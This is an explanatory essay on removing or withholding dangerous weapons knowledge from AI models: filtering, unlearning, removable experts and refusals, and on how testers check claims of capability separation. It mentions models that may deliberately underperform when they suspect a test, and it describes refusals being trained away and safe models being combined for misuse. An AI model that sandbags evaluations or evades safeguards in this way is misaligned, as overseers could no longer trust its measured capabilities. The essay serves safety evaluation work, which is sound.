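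The separation is deliberately incomplete. In the experiments with real subjects, the core also learned from half of the batches of restricted text, because this made the model better at those subjects when the modules were on. A developer with strict secrecy rules might not accept that. If a model trained this way learned from Critical Nuclear Weapon Design Information, even its core might count as secret.

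GRAM's results were close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although the team trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. A simpler method, which trained the core on filtered text and then added a small set of extra weights for each subject, did about as well as GRAM in most tests. GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on at once and when labels were missing. Nobody yet knows how well its separation of subjects holds up after the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

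### Unlearning, and why the knowledge comes back

Most models are already trained, and retraining a large one is expensive. *Unlearning* changes a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge.

Researchers disagree about what counts as unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue for a strict definition, under which unlearning succeeds only if the changed model is nearly indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the same data without the part to be forgotten. Many methods called unlearning aim for something else, such as making certain answers less likely, scrambling the model's internal activity or replacing one fact with another.

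Under the strict definition, judging a method by wrong answers alone is flawed. A model that was never trained on a certain chemistry book would still get some of the book's questions right, from other books or by reasoning. A model that refuses every question would get none right, so it might seem to have forgotten more than a model that never learned the material. Yoon and colleagues also describe a model trained on examples of mathematical reasoning that its developers had no permission to use. The model may stop reproducing the examples and still be better at mathematics because of them.

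One leading method, RMU, trains the model on text about the unwanted subject until its internal activity on that text moves towards a fixed random pattern, while keeping its activity on ordinary text close to what it was. The model then gives confused answers whenever the subject comes up. RMU is quick and doesn't require retraining the model from scratch, but it doesn't find and erase the weights that store each fact, so the knowledge may still be in the model.

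Further training can undo the jamming. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, a model treated with RMU regained its knowledge of biology after 13 million tokens of biology text. The model with deleted weights needed 92 million, the same as one trained with a strict filter. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as much text after they had replaced the medical words with blanks as it did after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after they had filtered whole documents. How much more durable filtering is than unlearning depends on how much the filter missed.

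The return of knowledge after training on *unrelated* text is stronger evidence that unlearning didn't remove it. If a model can answer questions about viruses again after training on general encyclopaedia articles, it can't have learned the answers from those articles, so they must have been in its weights all along. O'Brien and colleagues found that training on unrelated text quickly weakened another kind of safeguard added after training, while the filtered models did not change. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reviews research finding that, even without further training, unlearned models often produce supposedly forgotten information when questions are worded differently.

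### Moving knowledge into removable experts

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026), by Jin, Ma and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory, combines unlearning with the idea of removable parts. The team used *mixture-of-experts* models, which many developers now use. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks called experts, and a *router* sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3.5, one of the models the team used, has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers and uses eight at a time.

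Their method, REX, adds eight new experts to each layer of a finished model, copied from existing experts used more for hazardous text than for general text. The team then continues training so that hazardous text changes only the new experts and general text passes only through the old ones. The router learns to send hazardous text to the new experts. The old experts are no longer trained on hazardous text, so their knowledge of it fades. The team then removes the new experts and applies a light version of RMU to target any hazardous knowledge that remains.

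For Qwen3.5, this lowered the score on WMDP's biology questions from 83.2% to 32.4%, close to guessing. Putting the new experts back raised it to 80.8%, which is good evidence that they held much of the knowledge. Removing the experts lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, by 2.9 percentage points. The whole procedure left the MMLU score 5.2 points below the original model's.

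Jin and colleagues also gave each model the same further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, from which they had removed life-science material. The biology scores changed as follows:

| Version of Qwen3.5 | Before the further training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU alone, the strongest existing method here | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX, with the new experts attached during the training and removed afterwards | 32.4% | 42.8% |
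| REX, with the new experts removed before the training | 32.4% | 63.0% |

The paper's main result, 42.8%, applies to a developer who still has the removed experts and can attach them while training. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have them, so their situation is closer to the last row, where about 60% of the lost score came back without any life-science material. REX therefore protects a model well against later training by its own developer, but much less well against training by other people.

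The main reason is that knowledge remained in the rest of the network. Cutting out the new experts without the clean-up left the score at 62.9%, so the clean-up caused about 60% of the total drop, and training can undo that part.

Removable parts also give the developer something new to guard. The procedure concentrates much of the hazardous knowledge, previously spread through the whole model, in a small set of experts designed to fit a model that anyone can download. The developer can delete these experts, but then loses the version for authorised users.

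### Refusals and access rules

Refusal training adjusts a model's weights so that a refusal becomes the most likely response to certain requests, but it leaves the knowledge in place. As O'Brien wrote when announcing *Deep Ignorance*, people who have the weights can easily remove such a safeguard.

Two models can therefore give the same refusal for different reasons. If someone removed the safeguard, a model that had learned how to make a certain explosive might explain the method, while one that had never learned it would have nothing to explain, though it might invent something.

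Access rules, such as checking who customers are, blocking suspicious questions or screening answers, also leave the knowledge in the model. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by one of the organisations behind the study, argues that suppressing knowledge is plausible only when people have to use the model through the developer's monitored service. With GRAM, a customer who uses the model over the internet can't reach a module that is switched off, so the effect is the same as deletion. But a thief who copies all the weights from the company's server gets every module, so GRAM is only an access rule in that case.

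Refusals and access rules are still worth using because they take few resources, they can apply to one user and not another, and developers can change them within days of discovering a new danger. A developer who forgot to filter a subject out of the training data has to retrain the model or fall back on a weaker method. Each approach can also make up for weaknesses in the other. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding a safeguard after training made their filtered models worse at using dangerous information supplied in a prompt, which filtering alone had not done. None of the combinations they tried held up when a model was both trained further and given such information.

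### Knowledge that two tasks share

All of these methods depend on someone being able to define which knowledge is dangerous. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that should forget how to make bombs should lose only the step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry too. A model that keeps the chemistry may be able to work out the instructions, but removing the chemistry makes it less useful to students, doctors and engineers.

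In the experiments, removing dangerous knowledge mostly harmed performance in neighbouring subjects. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive weapons filter mostly damaged knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. In Jin and colleagues' study, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57–75% of the decline after REX removed hazardous biology. With another model, Intern-S2, RMU alone left the score in these subjects at 85.8%, while the full procedure, which is more durable, lowered it to 68.2%.

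Better labels can reduce the damage, as Rathi and Radford did by filtering words instead of documents, but they don't help when the same fact has both harmful and harmless uses. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may then be impossible with any method. They trained their nuclear module on general research papers on nuclear physics, not on weapon designs. Switching it off might make the model less useful both to someone planning a bomb and to a hospital physicist who works with radiation.

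Reasoning makes it harder to keep knowledge out of a model, because the model can work out some of what its training data leaves out. A model that can multiply can find that 127 times 46 is 5,842 even if every page giving that answer is deleted from its training data. A filter might likewise fail to keep out a basic weapon design, since the young physicists at Livermore worked one out from public science.

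The tests in these studies mostly measured whether models could predict text or answer short questions, and the filtered models were too weak to design anything. The studies are good evidence that developers can keep particular facts out of a model, but much weaker evidence that a highly capable model without those facts couldn't work out a design from the physics it still has.

How much knowledge a developer can safely remove depends on what the permitted task requires. A network that only aims a gun turret needs no chemistry or nuclear physics, so its developer can leave both out from the start. A general assistant for a weapons laboratory needs both, and filtering out the physics that a bomb shares with a reactor would make the assistant worse at its job.

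## How a claim of separation is tested

A developer who has filtered a model's training data, or trained a controller only on sensor readings, may want to claim that the resulting system can't help anyone build a weapon. Nobody can test that claim until the developer specifies who is trying to build the weapon and what other resources they have. Makers of safes handle the same problem with ratings. One common rating means a safe withstood 15 minutes of work by skilled testers using ordinary hand and power tools. It doesn't cover an hour's work or the use of explosives.

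### What the claim has to state

A tool has *capability separation* when it can do its task but lacks another specified capability, both on its own and when combined with other specified tools. To make this claim testable, a developer has to specify the tool, the missing capability, the users, and the other tools and effort available to them.

The claim "The turret's controller doesn't know how to build the turret" is too vague to test. A testable version would be that an engineer with no weapons experience could not produce a drawing of the firing mechanism that a weapons designer would accept as workable, even with a month, a copy of the controller's weights and a public chatbot.

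Whether an AI system can help build a weapon can depend on who is using it. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

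### Why absence is harder to show

One genuine success shows that a model has a capability, but failures can only make its absence more likely, because there are always more questions to ask the model and more ways to train it. Similarly, finding a lost key in a kitchen drawer settles whether it is in the house. Searching 20 drawers without finding it makes it less likely to be there, but it could still be in the next drawer.

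How much a failure counts depends on how good the search was. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have a capability or to lack it, and that a thorough test would reveal the capability 90% of the time if it were there. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the capability falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

If a test would reveal the capability only 20% of the time, failing it lowers the chance that the model has the capability from 50% to just 44%. A report that a model failed a test is therefore of little use unless readers also know how likely a capable model is to pass.

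A test also has to rule out correct answers that don't come from the model's own knowledge. A model may guess the right option out of four, or copy a correct description of a part from a document in the question.

### Training records and access records

For a narrow tool, training data records are often the best evidence that it doesn't know how to build the weapon. If a developer trained a controller from random starting weights on recordings of a turret's angles and speeds, an investigator could check those recordings in an afternoon. If they contain nothing about the weapon's design, the weights won't either. Access records matter too, because a tool can look up a fact it lacks if it has permission to open the right file.

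Records are much less useful for a language model, because nobody can read all of its training text and the model may work out some of what is missing.

Even a large cut in the training data on a subject may make little difference to how much a model knows about it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI filtered hazardous text out of the training data for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, and roughly halved several collections of biology data. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data hadn't been halved. After both models were trained further so that they wouldn't refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as its general ability would predict. Someone who knew only about the cut might have expected gpt-oss to do worse.

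### Knowledge benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers can give to many models. One example is WMDP, the multiple-choice test used in the filtering experiments. O'Brien and colleagues explain that subject experts wrote its biology questions, which cover topics such as virology and the use of viruses to carry genes.

A low score on WMDP is some evidence that a model lacks the harmless knowledge its questions test, and so perhaps the dangerous knowledge close to it, but a high score doesn't show that the model could guide anyone through making a weapon.

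Testers have to rule out refusal as the cause of a low score. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one of OpenAI's written biology tests because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals and trained it further, it scored higher than human experts.

Harder benchmarks use longer tasks, which can be difficult to mark. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 can design DNA fragments that get past the screening used by DNA companies and still assemble into a virus. The model met all the criteria for one virus out of ten. Even this success is doubtful evidence of the capability, because the automatic marking can pass designs that wouldn't work in a laboratory. It can also reject some that might work, and Anthropic plans to drop the test because of both problems.

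### Questions with secret answers

To test whether a model knows a secret weapon design, people with security clearances have to ask the questions and mark the answers. No public benchmark can do this, because the correct answers are secret. Cleared testers can recognise a correct detail that looks ordinary to everyone else and follow up on an answer that is nearly right.

The drawback is that outsiders may never learn the result. American nuclear officials questioned Claude in a top-secret environment, and Anthropic did not disclose the findings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. This secrecy is reasonable, because if officials told a company which of its model's answers were right, they would be confirming the secrets.

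Experts also disagree about how much a model helps. Anthropic asked specialists to rate Mythos 5.1's help with weapons scenarios from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights worthy of a world-leading expert). Two chemistry experts gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. The biology experts' median score was 2. With so few people, replacing one chemist could change the overall impression considerably.

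### Trying to bring the capability out

*Elicitation* is a serious effort to bring out everything a model can do, through prompting, tools or further training. Testers use it to reduce the chance that a model fails because they prompted it badly or because it refused.

Wallace and colleagues' study is a good example. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a budget of at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then did what that attacker might do to the larger version of gpt-oss:

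1. They rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests until it almost never refused.
2. They trained it to search the web while working on biology problems.
3. They gave it biology questions from public and internal collections, along with laboratory instructions containing deliberate errors for it to find.

The model became very good at written biology questions but remained worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3, an earlier OpenAI model, by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. Taking the most common of several independent answers from the model did not improve its results further.

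A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability if it gives novices meaningful help that lets them create known biological threats. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the further-trained model did not reach this level. That is much stronger evidence than the released version's refusals. But it came from the company that wanted to release the model, and it covers only the methods that OpenAI tried in 2025.

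Further training can also add knowledge to a model instead of bringing out what it already had. Wallace and colleagues didn't need to tell the two apart, because a real attacker could use the same training material. But someone who wants to know what was in the weights beforehand has to train the model on text that doesn't contain the answers. Researchers did this when they showed that "unlearned" knowledge came back after training on unrelated articles.

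A model might also deliberately do worse when it recognises a test. This concern is growing because Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than other recent Claude models that they were being tested, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

### Reading the model's internal activity

Testers who have a model's weights can look for knowledge without relying on the model's answers. They train a *probe*, a small classifier that tries to read a fact from the model's internal activity. Gekhman and colleagues used a probe to pick out right answers that models never gave.

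A probe can learn the facts it is meant to detect in the model. Suppose testers want to know whether a model has learned which towns are in France and which are in Spain. They train a probe to name the country from the model's activity on sentences about 200 towns. On new sentences about the same towns, the probe is right 95% of the time. This could be because the model has learned where the towns are, or because the activity shows only which town the sentence mentions and the probe has memorised the country for each one.

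A *control task* helps distinguish between these explanations. The testers toss a coin for each town, label the town "heads" or "tails", and train the same kind of probe to predict the label. The model has no information about how the coins landed, so if the probe does better than 50%, it has memorised the labels itself.

| Accuracy on countries | Accuracy on coin tosses | What the testers can conclude |
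|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | The probe could have learned nearly all of it |
| 95% | 55% | The model's activity probably contains information about the countries |

The testers can also leave some towns out of the probe's training and use only those for the final test. As with world models, they should check that the same kind of probe can't read the answer directly from the model's input.

Probes can detect information that a model leaves out of its answers, but a probe that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because the model may store it in a form that a simple classifier can't read. Testers also need to know the right answers to train a probe, so probing for a secret design still requires people with clearances. Even a successful probe doesn't show that the information it finds is useful.

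### Trials with people

An *uplift trial* measures usefulness directly. Researchers randomly divide people into a group that has the tool and a group that has only the usual resources, then compare how well the two groups do.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest published trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 of them could also use chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, which were steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in.

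Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the chatbots made no detectable difference to the main result.

The trial is much weaker evidence of no effect than those figures suggest. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the chatbot group to succeed. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other measurements favoured the chatbots. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the trial tracked, more people in the chatbot group got that far. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4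 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result from a trial done on computers. In it, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of problems for which the researchers had expert scores.

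Both trials used several of the same models, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the tasks than with the models. A chatbot can give a novice the answer to a written problem, but not the manual skill to use a pipette. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A developer who wants to claim that a tool can't help someone build a weapon therefore has to decide whether "build" means producing a plan or the weapon itself.

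Trials can also underestimate a tool when people use it badly. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models working alone often did better than the novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded a picture to the models. A more skilful user, or one with today's much stronger models, might have got more help.

### How developers decide on thresholds in 2026

Developers combine all this evidence into a judgement. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic set cut-offs above which it would consider a score notable. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where the cut-off was 0.80. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with pictures, where the cut-off was the experts' average of 0.221. Anthropic concluded that the model may have reached CB-1, acknowledged that it was hard to be sure, and applied the safeguards as if it had.

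The CB-2 decision depended much more on people's opinions. In one exercise, five biologists, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the five teams included experts in plant disease, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which ones. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

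Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2, despite this possible sign that it can replace a specialist. Reviewers had found that it rarely produced new ideas, built on users' weak plans instead of challenging them, sometimes misreported what published studies had found, and gave confident figures that turned out to be guesses. These reasons are sensible but hard for an outsider to check, because Anthropic didn't set a score at which they would stop being decisive.

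The judgement has been getting harder. In June 2026, Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models. In November it tested Mythos 5.2 with two new exercises. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one exercise and 14 of 16 in the other thought they could not have finished in time without the model, although no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the model fell short of CB-2, but wanted to know what result would have changed Anthropic's mind.

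OpenAI has sometimes avoided claiming that a model lacks a dangerous capability. In 2025, it treated its ChatGPT agent as having High biological and chemical capability without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In 2026, it put all three GPT-5.6 models in the same category. In August, it similarly announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out its highest level of hacking risk for a model called Astra.

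This approach makes sense when a missed capability would be disastrous and the extra safeguards are not too burdensome. Outsiders shouldn't read the resulting threshold decision as a measurement, since a company may treat a model as dangerous either because it has seen the capability or because its tests were too weak to rule it out.

### Testing tools together

Two tools can each fail at a task alone but succeed at it together. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested this with 300 requests for computer programs that worked but contained a particular security flaw. They combined a model that had the skill but refused the requests with a weaker one that complied but lacked the skill. Neither model succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone, but together they succeeded 43% of the time.

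The models are old and another language model marked the results, but the gap is too large to dismiss as a marking error. The size of the effect also varied a lot. When Jones and colleagues replaced the weaker model with a smaller one from the same family, the pair succeeded only 4% of the time. Testers therefore can't predict how a pair will perform from each model's score alone.

Tools presented as separate can also share the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says this is true of its two products, with Fable having stronger safeguards. Customers may experience them as different tools, but a thief who stole Fable's weights would have Mythos's knowledge. A company that builds both its harmless-looking monitor and its chatbot on one base model has the same problem.

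A shared document store can pass information between programs even when their models have nothing in common. Suppose one program reads weapon drawings and saves summaries of them in a shared folder, and another program, which helps visitors, can search that folder. The visitors' program then has access to the drawings' contents through the summaries, even though nobody gave it the drawings.

The number of combinations grows quickly. With ten tools there are

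(10 × 9) / 2 = 45 pairs and (10 × 9 × 8) / (3 × 2) = 120 triples

For ten tools, running 300 trials on every pair and triple would take 49,500 trials, not counting larger groups. Testers therefore have to choose which combinations to test, and the best candidates are tools that share weights or documents, tools that pass results to each other, and pairs in which one tool proposes designs and the other scores them.

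Testers can also give a team all ten tools at once. Someone who has all ten can ignore seven of them, so if the task can't be done with the whole set, it can't be done with any two or three of them. (This reasoning fails if one tool blocks the others, as a monitor might, so the team should also work with the blocking switched off.) But a team's failure doesn't prove that the task can't be done, because the team could easily spend a month without trying the right three tools together. Testing the full set is therefore a useful addition to testing the most worrying combinations, but can't replace it.

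### An invented site-defence system

Suppose a company sells a system that defends a depot by firing small missiles at hostile drones. The system has these parts:

- A controller with 50,000 weights reads the radar and points the launcher.
- A text monitor marks each message that staff send to the assistant as "concerning" or "benign", and flags the concerning ones for a supervisor.
- The assistant, a general language model, answers questions and can search the depot's documents.

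The company claims that the system "contains no missile design knowledge". The testers replace this with a claim they can check. They list 50 secret details of the missile's design, such as the material of a certain part. The new claim is that a technician with an ordinary staff account, the public internet and a month to try can't use the system to obtain any of them.

They start with each part on its own. All of the results here are invented:

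| Evidence | Controller | Monitor | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and access records | Radar readings and launcher angles only; it can open no documents | Labelled messages, on top of a downloaded language model whose training text nobody has fully recorded | The same downloaded model; it can search 4,000 documents |
| Knowledge benchmark | Not possible, because it can't answer questions | The underlying model scores 61%, where guessing gives 25% | 61% |
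| Questions from cleared engineers | Its aim reveals roughly how fast the missile flies | It gives the same verdict on true and false versions of the 50 details | It gives none of the 50 details |
| Elicitation | Testers with the weights get a better estimate of the missile's speed | With further training, it answers general questions about rockets | Without refusals, it explains more about rockets but gives none of the details |
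| Probe with a control task | It finds the drone's distance, which the radar already supplies | It can't tell true details from false ones | It can't tell true details from false ones |
| Uplift trial | Not worth running unless the other evidence raises a concern | Users see no verdicts, so there is nothing to test | Students design a harmless model rocket faster with it |

The controller's records are the strongest evidence in the table. The controller could have learned how the missile flies from its data, because it has to aim ahead of a moving drone, but speed isn't on the list of 50 details. The testers should still ask whether the company trained it in a simulator that used the missile's blueprints. The probe adds little because every recording involves the same type of missile. The material of a part never changes, so the probe has no examples of different materials to learn from.

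How much someone could learn from the monitor depends on their access to it. A technician never sees its verdicts, and even someone who did couldn't use them to find the right details, because the monitor treats true and false ones alike. But a thief who stole its weights would have a general language model that knows a good deal about rockets, so the company couldn't claim that the monitor knows only a list of warning signs.

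The testers have to distinguish the claim that the assistant doesn't know the secret details of this missile from the claim that it couldn't help anyone build any missile. Nothing suggests that it knows the secret details. But it clearly knows things that would help someone design a rocket, as the benchmark and the students' results indicate, so the testers would already have good evidence against the second claim if the company had made it.

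Then they test the parts together, trying all three pairs and the group of three. The assistant and the monitor fail as a pair. An engineer had pasted part of a drawing into a message to the assistant, and the monitor had correctly flagged the message and saved a copy for the supervisor in the depot's document store. When a tester with a technician's account asks about that part, the assistant searches the store, finds the message and gives the material. Each tool had passed alone and neither malfunctioned, but the tester's one success is enough to refute the claim.

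The company moves the flagged messages to a store that the assistant can't search, and checks the other documents for design details. The testers then run an uplift trial on the whole system. They hire 600 technicians, who each spend a day trying to obtain any of the 50 details, 300 with the system and 300 with only the internet, and nobody in either group succeeds.

By the rule of three, 0 successes in 300 independent trials leaves an upper bound of about 3/300, or 1%, on the success rate at the usual 95% confidence level. That applies to one-day attempts by technicians like these, using this version of the system. The claim was about a technician with a month. If the true rate were 1% a day, someone who tried on 20 working days would have a chance of

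1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

and perhaps a higher one, since people learn from their failures. The trials are therefore too short to support the claim as the testers wrote it.

The bound also depends on the trials being independent. If the company had hired 30 technicians for ten days each, and success depended mostly on the technician's skill, the testers would have had the equivalent of about 30 independent trials. The upper bound would then be closer to 10%.

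The controller appears well separated from the missile's design, judging mainly by its training records. The monitor is separated for staff who use the system normally, but someone who stole its weights would get general knowledge about rockets. The assistant is separated from this missile's secret details only as long as those details stay out of the documents it can search. For the whole system, the company can claim that one-day attempts by ordinary technicians probably succeed less than 1% of the time. It can't yet make that claim about a month's effort, a skilled missile engineer or someone who has stolen the weights. The company will have to test the system again if it replaces the language model or adds a new set of manuals.
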